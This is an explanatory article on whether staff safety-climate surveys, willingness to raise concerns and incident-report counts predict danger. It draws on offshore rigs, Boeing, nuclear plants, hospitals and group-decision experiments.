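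Of the crew members surveyed on Deepwater Horizon, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt there were not always enough people to work safely. The reviewers still called the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes their finding that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on those within the rig's immediate control. But the crew thought they had little influence over Transocean's divisional or corporate management.

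These findings can be reconciled. The 46% figure comes from a question about whether anyone on the rig was afraid, so it does not measure the share of the crew who were afraid themselves. A single frightened colleague whom everyone knew could have produced a high figure. A driller might trust his own supervisor and also know of someone who had kept quiet.

Newspapers and the company emphasised different answers after the accident. The New York Times, in a passage reproduced by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that workers feared reprisals and believed drilling took priority over maintenance. Transocean replied that the newspaper had taken the criticisms out of context, according to Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns*. The crew answered the survey before the blowout, but the divisional summary containing the favourable verdict is dated 2 July 2010, ten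 weeks after it, and may reflect hindsight.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive had judged other Transocean rigs more harshly. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that the agency inspected four rigs in the North Sea in 2009 and found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". None of the four had a disaster comparable to Deepwater Horizon's. The two reviews used different methods, so nobody can rank all the rigs on one scale, but an assessor reading both would have had little reason to single out Deepwater Horizon.

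The Lloyd's Register survey also covered only Transocean, one of the companies involved. BP's engineers designed the well, and Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. Halliburton's managers onshore let the job continue, apparently without first getting good results. The survey could not show whether engineers at BP or Halliburton felt able to object.

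### Boeing and Snorre Alpha

The FAA certifies new aircraft and delegates some of that work to manufacturers' own employees. These employees may have to reject their employer's designs, so pressure from managers is a particular danger. Boeing surveyed its employees in this role in November 2016. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, told colleagues in a letter that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure. Twenty-nine percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it, but more than 80% expressed confidence in the procedures for dealing with such pressure.

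The first of two 737 MAX crashes came nearly two years later, in October 2018, and the second in March 2019. Together they killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses the survey under the heading of production pressure, and The New Daily (2020) cites the survey in its account of the congressional findings.

The survey was an imprecise warning about the MAX because, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, it covered staff working on a range of airliners. Its percentages therefore include responses from people who certified aircraft that did not crash. Outsiders also couldn't easily have used the survey, since the House committee got the results from an individual and not from the documents that Boeing formally handed over.

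A supervisor on the MAX assembly line gave a more specific warning when he told senior managers about schedule pressure in June 2018, four months before the first crash. He was worried about the production line, but both crashes involved flight-control software. Pressure on staff may indicate trouble throughout a company without showing which part of the product will fail.

A staff survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian offshore platform, gave no warning of the serious gas blowout there in November 2004. The safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared the survey's favourable results with the findings of investigators after the blowout, who were much more critical of the organization than its staff had been. The investigators' hindsight could explain some of the difference.

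The questionnaire may also have been unable to detect the problem. Branch and Olson (2011), in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, concluded that some of the most powerful parts of a culture are assumptions that people do not reliably report. Staff with one of Choo's blind spots can honestly rate their workplace highly.

### Comparing many sites

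Studies of many sites usually report their results as correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship between two measures. In these studies, a negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer incidents. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between sites that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of −0.3 corresponds to 9%.

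Researchers studying oil and gas platforms have mostly looked at hydrocarbon leaks, which can cause explosions but are far more common. Kongsvik and colleagues' *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) used survey answers from 2,188 people on one company's 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks over the following 12 months. The climate score explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did, which suggests that it could give an assessor information that equipment data would not.

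Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors*, examined Norway's entire offshore industry, using a questionnaire that goes to all employees on offshore installations. They also found significant correlations between safety climate and the number of leaks. Several earlier attempts to link such data sources had been inconclusive, so this one may have succeeded by luck, although it was also the most extensive. Both offshore results concern safety climate in general and do not isolate the willingness to raise concerns.

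Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, reported results for individual survey statements. They matched the answers of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer with each site's records of environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage for the year before and the year after the survey. The best predictor was agreement that the site did a good job of routine housekeeping, which correlated at −0.44 with minor fires and explosions in the following year. Agreement that colleagues promptly corrected safety problems correlated at −0.34 with the same outcome.

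None of the survey's twelve statements covered whether people felt safe raising a concern. The closest was probably one about operators having the power to take corrective action, including shutting equipment down, when a safety device failed. Responses to it were unrelated to any kind of incident. Prompt correction of problems is indirectly relevant to dissent, because staff who see problems fixed have less reason to think speaking up is futile.

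Payne and colleagues calculated 288 correlations, of which 15 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 14. All 15 were in the expected direction and 14 of them involved only two statements, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the result needs to be confirmed at other companies before anyone uses housekeeping as a warning sign. The researchers left out the most severe incidents because there were too few to analyse.

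### Nuclear plants and the willingness to raise concerns

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) covers speaking up in the most detail of these studies. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites (97% of the total) answered a questionnaire. The researchers sorted 60 of its items into nine groups. One group of six items measured willingness to raise concerns, for example by asking whether respondents could report their own mistakes to a supervisor without fear. The researchers then compared each site's average scores with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

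The table gives some of the correlations for the whole questionnaire and for those six items. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Outcome | Whole survey, 2010 | Whole survey, 2011 | Raising concerns, 2010 | Raising concerns, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* | −0.29* | −0.31* |
| Allegations to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* | −0.16 | −0.38* |
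| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* | −0.31* | −0.24 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* | −0.22 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 | −0.37* | −0.16 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.21 |

The whole survey correlated significantly with seven of the eleven outcomes that the researchers examined for 2011, and the items on raising concerns correlated significantly with three. Sites where staff were less willing to raise concerns in 2010 had more unplanned shutdowns the next year, which is direct evidence that willingness to speak up is a leading indicator. The relationship is modest, with about 10% of the variation shared, and a shutdown is much less serious than a reactor accident. The 2010 figures are less useful for testing prediction because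 they include incidents from before the survey.

Allegations are safety concerns that reach the regulator from outside its own inspections. The researchers counted those from each site's personnel. Workers who are reluctant to speak to their managers may go to the regulator instead. The correlation with allegations therefore shows that one sign of trouble with dissent preceded another, but it doesn't establish that the plant was more dangerous.

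Willingness to raise concerns was also hard to separate from the rest of the survey, with a correlation of 0.87 with the overall score. When the researchers put all nine groups of items into one statistical model, willingness to raise concerns made no significant contribution of its own to any outcome. It may still matter, because a model with nine overlapping measures and only 63 sites can easily miss a real effect. But an assessor who already had a full safety climate survey could not count on the six items about raising concerns to add much.

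Another group of items, which the researchers labelled "questioning attitude", correlated more strongly with allegations (−0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). It also concerns speaking up, since it includes the statement that personnel "promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety". But it is about what people at the plant do, whereas the item about reporting one's own mistakes is about whether the respondent feels afraid.

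The weakest group of questions was about personal responsibility, with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average answer was 6.54 out of 7. Nearly everyone accepts the duty to speak up, even at plants where doing so is difficult, so these questions cannot distinguish one plant from another.

The worker accident rate did not correlate significantly with the whole survey in either year. BP's executives had relied on a similar measure at Texas City and were reassured when it improved. If the American nuclear results hold in other industries, a low injury rate is not a good reason to dismiss what staff say about larger hazards.

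### Whether climate predicts accidents or remembers them

A poor survey score can come before an accident or result from one. Workers who have seen a colleague burned may, with good reason, rate their company's commitment to safety lower. A survey that only reflected past accidents would be a lagging indicator, even if it correlated well with the accident record.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have consistently found that safety climate is related to accidents. Morrow and colleagues summarise three. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between organizations' safety climate and safety outcomes across six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 with injury rates across 11 studies. Clarke (2006) found correlations of 0.22 and 0.35 between climate and involvement in accidents, depending on study design. These averages are corrected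 for imprecise measurement, so they estimate what a perfect survey would show. The relationship will be weaker in the imperfect surveys that assessors have to use.

Meta-analyses differ on whether safety climate predicts injuries better than injuries predict climate. Payne and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Beus and colleagues, report that Beus and colleagues found injuries to be the slightly better predictor. Clarke found the reverse, with an average association between climate and accidents of 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at earlier accidents and 0.35 in six that followed people forward. Six is a small number of studies, and the two meta-analyses combined different sets of research.

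Individual studies that followed workplaces over time also had mixed results. Neal and Griffin (2006), whose work Morrow and colleagues also review, tracked work groups for five years. Safety climate affected behaviour, which predicted accidents the following year, but climate did not predict those accidents directly. Mearns and colleagues (2003) studied 13 offshore installations and found relationships in the expected direction, but they were not statistically significant.

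Within single studies, survey scores often correlate about equally well with past and future incidents. Kongsvik and colleagues found that poor climate scores were associated with more leaks in both the 12 months before the survey and the 12 months after. Payne and colleagues concluded that climate was generally as good a leading indicator as a lagging one, although ten of their 15 significant correlations were with earlier incidents.

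This pattern could arise simply because some sites have more incidents every year and their staff know it. Suppose that a climate score has a correlation of −0.4 with both last year's and next year's leaks, and that the two years' leak counts have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Among platforms with the same number of leaks last year, the correlation between the score and next year's leaks is then only about −0.18. If leak counts vary more from year to year, with a correlation of 0.3, it is about −0.32, so a survey can add more to the incident record.

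Regulators who receive full incident records should therefore ask what a survey adds to them. Even a survey that only reflects past incidents is useful to an assessor without those records, because staff remember incidents that the company has not disclosed. Workers at the Texas City refinery, for example, could have told an outsider a good deal about its history.

### From many sites to one

Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, asked whether a manager could have used a survey to foresee trouble at a particular installation. They examined safety climate data from before three major close calls in Norway's offshore industry. A year beforehand, only one of the three installations scored below the industry average. Scores had changed so little over time that the researchers doubted the trends would have prompted managers to act. They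 called their results inconclusive.

This is compatible with the correlations found across whole groups of sites. If the correlation between survey score and actual danger across 100 platforms were −0.3, and both followed a bell curve, an inspectorate that visited the ten platforms with the worst scores would on average find two of the ten most dangerous, compared with one if it chose at random. At −0.45, the strongest correlation that Morrow and colleagues found for their whole survey, it would find about three. The scores would help inspectors decide where to spend their time, but they would still miss most of the dangerous platforms.

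The same assumptions give the chance that any one platform is among the most dangerous 10%. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and about two-thirds of platforms score within one standard deviation of the average.

| Platform's survey score | Chance of being among the most dangerous tenth |
|---|---|
| 2.5 standard deviations worse than average | 29% |
| 1 standard deviation worse | 15% |
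| Average | 9% |
| 1 standard deviation better | 5% |

An extreme result is worth acting on. The Telos consultants, who had never seen such worry anywhere else, were describing a result close to the top row. Moderate differences provide little information, and a good score means the risk is only halved, so it would be a mistake to treat a rig as safe because reviewers had called it "relatively strong".

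With a correlation of −0.3, about seven in ten of the most dangerous platforms would score below average. In a sample of three such platforms, exactly one would score below average about 18% of the time, compared with about 38% if scores had no connection with danger. The finding by Kvalheim and colleagues is therefore some evidence against safety climate as a predictor, but three cases are far too few to outweigh the studies of many sites.

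Sampling error makes it even harder to judge a single site, especially on speaking up. In the nuclear survey, an average of 46 people responded at each site. Sites' scores on the whole questionnaire varied nearly four times as much as chance differences among respondents would produce. Their scores on willingness to raise concerns varied only about twice as much as chance would produce, so roughly half of that variation was noise. To reduce the noise to a fifth of the variation, the researchers would have needed around 170 respondents per site.

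Tracking a site over time is difficult for the same reason. With 46 respondents in each survey, a site's score for willingness to raise concerns would have to fall by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale to be distinguishable from chance. After allowing for noise, the typical difference between one nuclear site and the average was only about 0.15 points. A plant could therefore go from average to one of the worst in the country for speaking up, and a survey of that size might not clearly show the change.

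## Hospitals, and why more reports can mean less danger

Hospitals harm patients often enough for researchers to study the harm directly, whereas reactor accidents and blowouts are so rare that researchers mostly have to study leaks and shutdowns. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that about one hospital inpatient in ten suffers an adverse event, roughly an injury caused by care rather than illness, and that about half of these events are preventable. Many hospitals also do similar work, and billing records and death registers provide some outcome data that do not depend on what staff choose to report.

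Hospitals also count incident reports, in which staff record errors, injuries and near misses. Most of these reports are not dissent, since a nurse who records a patient's fall is not disagreeing with anyone. But a nurse who is afraid to admit a mistake will probably also be afraid to challenge a doctor's, so incident reports are a good test of whether an assessor can judge danger by how often staff speak up.

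### Edmondson's nursing units

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who later studied the Columbia accident, joined a team of Harvard researchers measuring drug errors in hospitals. Her job was to find out whether well-run units made fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper.

The study covered eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that had hurt a patient or could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Edmondson separately sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied.

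She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. A unit's error rate correlated with its staff's rating of the nurse manager's coaching (0.74), the quality of relationships in the unit (0.74), and how well members thought the unit performed (0.76). Adjusting for the severity of patients' illnesses made the link slightly stronger, so sicker patients did not explain the result.

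Edmondson explained that a recorded error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how many they are willing to reveal. The recorded rates alone fit two accounts equally well. If all eight units had made 25 errors per thousand patient-days, the unit with the lowest rate would have revealed about 9% of its errors and the unit with the highest about 95%. If every unit had revealed the same share of its errors, the unit with the highest rate would have made ten times as many as the unit with the lowest.

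Other parts of the data supported the first account. Errors known only because someone had volunteered them correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also turned up in the chart review, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which nobody had reason to hide, showed no relationship with the unit characteristics Edmondson tested. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight units by how openly they discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.

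Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes hospital units at two extremes, punitive and open. In the punitive units, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old" after an error. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

With only eight units, an observed correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The questionnaire's measure of willingness to report correlated with error rates at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Better units also intercepted more errors before they reached the patient, so they may have recorded more partly because they caught more. Edmondson wrote that actual and detected errors were "confounded inextricably", and she did not claim to have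 shown that open units were safer. Researchers can avoid this problem in simulations with clinical teams by planting the error themselves, but they can't reasonably do that on a working ward.

Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences were also specific to small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depended a lot on particular doctors and nurse managers. A hospital's average score can therefore hide a ward where nobody dares to mention a mistake.

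### Safety climate and harm to patients

To find out whether open workplaces are safer, researchers need a measure of harm that does not rise when staff become more candid. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) compared a 2004 staff survey at 91 American hospitals with a combined score, drawn largely from billing data, for events that suggest unsafe care. These events include bed sores, bleeding after surgery and infections caught during care, according to a summary of the study, *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events that can potentially harm*. Hospitals with a better safety climate had fewer such events. So did hospitals where fewer staff associated mistakes with shame and blame, the part of the survey closest to speaking-up climate.

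Singer and colleagues also separated the answers by rank and found that front-line workers' views of the safety climate predicted the risk of these events, but senior managers' views did not. An assessor who interviewed only executives would have missed the more predictive answers. The difference may be partly statistical, because a hospital has few senior managers and an average of a few answers is unreliable.

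*Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* describes a related analysis of 92 hospitals by management level. The hospitals where managers and front-line workers disagreed most also tended to have the worst safety climates. The disagreement resembles the gap Feynman found between NASA's managers and engineers, but some of its link to poor climate is arithmetic. If managers everywhere give positive answers, the gap will be widest where front-line workers give the most negative ones, and the managers' answers will add no information.

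The wider literature is mostly consistent with Singer's main result. Vikan and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, and in 76% of them better safety culture went with fewer adverse events. Chance alone would not produce so many, but counting significant results doesn't measure the size of the effect. Some of the significant results may be due to chance after testing many combinations, as in the study by Payne and colleagues, and journals may be less likely to publish null results. In an earlier review, Groves (2013) pooled ten studies and found no significant association.

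The individual studies in the review by Vikan and colleagues vary enormously.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, 2016 | 7 US hospitals | Correlations as strong as −0.96 between culture scores and infections after colon surgery |
| Birkmeyer, 2013 | 22 US hospitals, 24,117 patients | Fewer surgical complications where surgeons and nurses rated safety culture higher |
| Davenport, 2007 | 52 US hospitals, 57,880 patients | Climate unrelated to deaths or complications; better communication with doctors went with fewer complications |
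| Ausserhofer, 2013 | 132 units in 35 Swiss hospitals | No association with falls, infections, pressure ulcers or medication errors |
| Brubakk, 2019 | 20 Norwegian hospitals, 46,026 patients | More deaths within seven days where climate scores were lower |

A correlation of −0.96 would mean that a questionnaire accounted for 92% of the differences in infection rates, which is hard to believe of any questionnaire. Samples of seven hospitals can easily produce exaggerated figures. The larger studies have mixed results but together make it likely that climate and harm are related. An assessor should expect a relationship closer to the modest correlations from nuclear plants than to Fan's.

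In one study from the review that bears directly on Edmondson's result, Camargo and colleagues (2012) had reviewers read 9,821 charts from 62 emergency units. Safety climate was unrelated to preventable adverse events, but units with a better climate had more intercepted near misses (rate ratio 1.79). Because these came from charts, a greater willingness to fill in forms cannot easily explain the difference. Staff in those units may have been quicker to catch errors, or to record catching them. An assessor who added near misses to injuries would have ranked the units with a better climate as more dangerous.

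Research on psychological safety is less conclusive. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) found only nine studies that used objective outcomes, and five of them had a significant result. Several of those outcomes were counts of reported errors, so it is hard to tell whether a higher count is good or bad. In one hospital, Brimhall and colleagues found that work groups with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, the opposite of what one would expect from Edmondson's explanation. Defenders of psychological safety can attribute more reports to candour and fewer to the team having learned from its mistakes. Because either result fits, an assessor cannot use the idea to interpret report counts until somebody measures the errors independently.

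Hannes Leroy's team came closer to separating the two effects. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*, the researchers surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and examined reported errors six months later. Teams that gave safety protocols higher priority reported fewer errors, while teams with more psychological safety reported more. A single count of reported errors combines both influences, so a team that improved on both might show no change.

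Few studies isolate speaking up, and those that do often use one questionnaire to measure both cause and effect. *The relationship between patient safety culture and patient safety competency with adverse events* found that, among 338 nurses in Iran, each extra point of comfort with speaking up was associated with 48% lower odds of medication errors. The nurses reported both their comfort and their errors themselves. A nurse in a good mood may rate herself as outspoken and also remember fewer mistakes, while one who fears speaking up may not admit her errors to a researcher. Kane, Munn and colleagues (2023), in *Defining Speaking Up in the Healthcare System*, found that only 43 of 294 articles defined the term.

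### England's incident reports

In 2003 the National Health Service (NHS) in England set up the National Reporting and Learning System to collect incident reports from hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. It became the world's largest collection of such reports. Regulators were using trusts' reporting rates to judge their safety, so researchers wanted to know what the rates measured.

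*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined the first incident reports from all acute hospitals in England. Reporting rates rose steadily over the 18 months studied. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better safety culture scores in the NHS staff survey and better risk-management ratings from the body that handled negligence claims. Falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that their staff were also reporting incidents that were easier to leave unrecorded. But reporting rates had no apparent association with death rates adjusted for patient mix.

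In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) examined 5.9 million reports from 148 trusts. They compared the trusts in detail for 2011, when the typical trust filed 5.9 reports per 100 admissions. The reporting rate had a correlation of −0.01 with adjusted mortality and 0.09 with patients' ratings of their care. With that many trusts, the true correlation with mortality is unlikely to be much stronger than 0.2 in either direction. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

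The two papers have nearly the same findings. Each team found that higher reporting rates went with a better reporting culture, and neither found a link with mortality. The papers can seem to disagree about whether a high count is good news because Hutchinson and colleagues emphasised what the rate indicates about culture, while Howell and colleagues asked whether it could rank hospitals by safety. A rate can indicate a good reporting culture and still be unable to rank hospitals. According to Howell and colleagues, the earlier team had attributed the missing link with mortality to low reporting rates. The later study ruled out that explanation, since it still found no link after annual reports had grown to more than a million.

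Howell and colleagues also compared reporting rates with individual questions in the staff survey.

| Staff survey question | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Does the trust encourage reporting? | 0.26* |
| Does it tell staff about incidents? | 0.23* |
| Do staff hear about changes made after reports? | 0.20* |
| Have you reported an incident in the last month? | 0.18* |
| Does it keep reports confidential? | 0.17* |
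| Does it punish people involved in incidents? | −0.18* |
| Have you seen an incident in the last month? | 0.09 |

An asterisk again marks a statistically significant result. The last row is the most informative. Trusts' reporting rates had no detectable correlation with the share of staff who had seen something go wrong, but they were higher where staff felt more encouraged to report it. This supports Edmondson's explanation with a sample many times larger than hers. But the correlations are small. Even the strongest, 0.26, leaves about 93% of the variation in reporting rates unexplained, so the number of reports is a poor measure of both openness and danger.

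The evidence on negligence claims is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract describes a significant link between more reports and fewer claims, but the detailed results show a correlation of only −0.15, which is not significant. Howell and colleagues did find that trusts with more claims per bed reported more incidents that had harmed a patient. They suggest that staff may document an injury carefully when they expect a lawsuit.

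The main difficulty is underreporting. Howell and colleagues cite a comparison of one NHS hospital's incident reports with its patients' case notes, in which the reports identified only about 5% of the errors that had caused harm. Suppose harmful errors at such a hospital fall by a fifth while the share that staff report rises from 5% to 10%. The hospital is safer, but its count of reported harmful errors rises by 60%. Corporate hotline counts are hard to interpret for the same reason, and companies usually have no equivalent of case notes to check them against.

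### The Freedom to Speak Up index

The staff survey is a more direct measure than the reports. Howell and colleagues give a median of 399 respondents per trust on the incident questions, so chance differences among respondents matter much less than in the nuclear survey.

One pair of questions in the current survey asks staff whether they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, and whether they are confident that their organization would address them. A second pair asks the same about concerns of any kind. Each pair distinguishes fear of speaking up from doubt that it would achieve anything. In the 2023 survey, about 62% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organization would act on it.

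Guardians who help staff raise concerns have worked in English trusts since Sir Robert Francis recommended them in a 2015 review of whistleblowing in the NHS. The National Guardian's Office, which led and trained them, built a Freedom to Speak Up index from four questions in the older survey. The questions covered whether the trust treated staff involved in errors fairly and encouraged reporting, and whether respondents knew how to report unsafe practice and would feel secure doing so. A trust's index was the average percentage of favourable answers.

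That average hid large differences between questions. In the 2019 survey, about 95% of staff knew how to report unsafe practice, but only about 60% thought their trust treated people involved in errors fairly. The first figure is so high that trusts can differ little on it, as with the nuclear workers' near-unanimous acceptance of a duty to speak up. A trust could also raise its index by advertising its reporting procedure without making anyone less afraid to report.

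The office reported that trusts with higher scores tended to have better ratings from the Care Quality Commission, England's hospital inspectorate. This doesn't prove that open trusts are safer, because the ratings are not independent of the survey. Inspectors read staff survey results before they visit, and how a trust treats people who speak up is part of how they rate its leadership. Howell and colleagues note that the inspectorate also looked at incident-reporting rates. If a poor survey score makes inspectors more suspicious, scores will correlate with ratings even if patients at low-scoring trusts are no worse off.

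Ratings may also influence surveys, because staff may answer the next survey more bitterly after inspectors publicly call their trust inadequate. An inspectorate could measure both effects by withholding the survey results from some inspection teams, just as Edmondson's second researcher worked without seeing her data, and by comparing each rating with the survey taken before it. Until somebody does that, outcomes that inspectors don't set are a better test. Howell and colleagues cite a study by Pinder and colleagues that found only weak correlations between staff survey results and hospital mortality, although these were in the expected direction.

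In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended closing the National Guardian's Office as a separate body but keeping guardians in individual trusts, and the government accepted this. The office's national work was to pass to NHS England, which ministers were merging into the health department. The survey questions can continue without the office, but the job of comparing trusts on speaking up moves closer to the people who run the health service.

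### How to read a count

The details behind a total number of reports can help an assessor tell danger from candour. Severity is the most useful detail, because a death is harder to hide than a near miss. Suppose a hospital files 90 near-miss reports and 10 reports of severe harm one year. If its staff become twice as willing to report near misses, the next year's figures will be about 180 and 10. If the hospital becomes twice as dangerous, they will be about 180 and 20. The totals, 190 and 200, are almost the same, but reports of severe harm double only when the hospital becomes more dangerous.

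Severe events are rare, though, which limits how precisely an assessor can compare hospitals. Of the nearly 400,000 incidents that English trusts reported in 2011, staff classed 688 as deaths, or fewer than five per trust. Chance alone could easily give one trust three deaths and an equally safe trust seven. The person reporting also decides how severe an incident was, and Howell and colleagues found that doctors were much more likely than other staff to report deaths. A change in who files reports can therefore look like a change in patient harm.

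The share of reports made anonymously indicates whether people feel safe giving their names. The guardians handled about 7,000 cases in the year to March 2018, of which about 18% were anonymous. Six years later they handled more than 32,000, of which fewer than 10% were anonymous. Growing confidence in the system explains this pattern better than growing danger does, though trusts had also appointed more guardians. Most of the later cases did not concern patients' safety, so an assessor should separate cases by subject before drawing conclusions about risk. A low anonymous share can also mislead if people who would only have complained anonymously have stopped complaining.

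The time an organization takes to answer helps predict whether reports will continue. In *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals*, a nurse who had reported an error once or twice said, "I don't know what was done by the administration". *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* found that feedback about errors was more strongly associated with frequent reporting (a coefficient of 0.37) than open communication or a non-punitive response to error were (about 0.04 each). Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2024), in *Speaking Up and Taking Action*, surveyed 14,943 health workers over time and found that psychological safety was more strongly associated with safety improvement where staff treated problems as something to solve together. Managers can shorten response times by sending everyone a form letter, and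 the FAA's reply about the Washington hotspots would also have counted as an answer, so an assessor needs to read a sample of the answers.

An assessor can also track how the number of reports changes after a known event. For example, a hospital might publicly dismiss a nurse over a drug error and then see reports of drug errors drop from 40 a month to 15. If the pharmacy is dispensing as many drugs as before, and doctors are ordering antidotes for overdoses just as often, the wards have probably not become safer. The 25 missing reports are a rough measure of how many errors staff now keep to themselves each month.

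## Experiments and cockpit recordings

A hospital where staff speak freely may be safer for that reason, or because it also has better managers, newer equipment and enough nurses. Surveys can't fully separate these explanations. They also rely on people's own accounts of speaking up, and Noort and colleagues warned in their review that these may differ from what people do. Experimenters can set up a disagreement or a hazard and watch how people respond. Cockpit voice recordings don't allow that control, but they capture what crews said in real emergencies.

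### Groups that disagree before they decide

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps a group even when every member is wrong. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose a long-haul pilot for an airline from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In the main conditions, each student was given all four good points of every weaker candidate but only two of the bad ones, along with three good and three bad points of C. In a trial of this partial information on 83 other students, only nine picked C. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because members can find the best option only by combining what they know.

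The students first stated their preferences separately. The researchers then put them into groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and gave other groups the full information for comparison.

| Group before the discussion | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
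| Every member had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups benefited most from a dissenter who was right, but disagreement also helped when every member was wrong. Video recordings suggest that it helped by prolonging discussion. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information. Groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%, and one of them exchanged no information before choosing. Longer discussions brought out more about C, which statistically accounted for the better choices. An assessor who credited an organization only for objections that proved correct would miss this benefit.

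The evidence that disagreement helps is modest. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 7% and 26% about 4% of the time. Assignment was only partly random, since the researchers had to build groups from the preferences students already had. Stasser and Titus, who introduced this kind of task in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. In their experiment, 12% of the groups meant to disagree chose correctly, compared with 24% of those meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier experiment mostly failed to create the disagreement it was meant to test. Stasser and Titus tried to divide groups by giving members different information, which produced the intended preferences in at most 15 of 57 groups.

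The pilot task was also designed to make first impressions misleading. Every group that started out unanimous, with only partial information, favored a weak candidate, so the experiment could not show how often a dissenter talks a group out of a good decision. Unanimity would be much less worrying in an organization whose first judgments are usually sound.

### Assigned dissent

Some managers try to get the benefits of disagreement by asking someone to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this would work, and she describes her first test of it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants believed they were discussing compensation for an injured person with three others by computer, but the researchers had written the others' messages in advance. The participants all favoured a low award. In two versions of the experiment,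 one of the supposed group members made the same arguments for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. The sincere dissenter prompted more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the advocates. The advocate known to believe the assigned position did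 no better than the other two. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached a correct decision. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. The results are compatible if an assigned critic is better than none but worse than a genuine dissenter. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) supports the idea that genuine dissent works better. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that favoured their preferred option.

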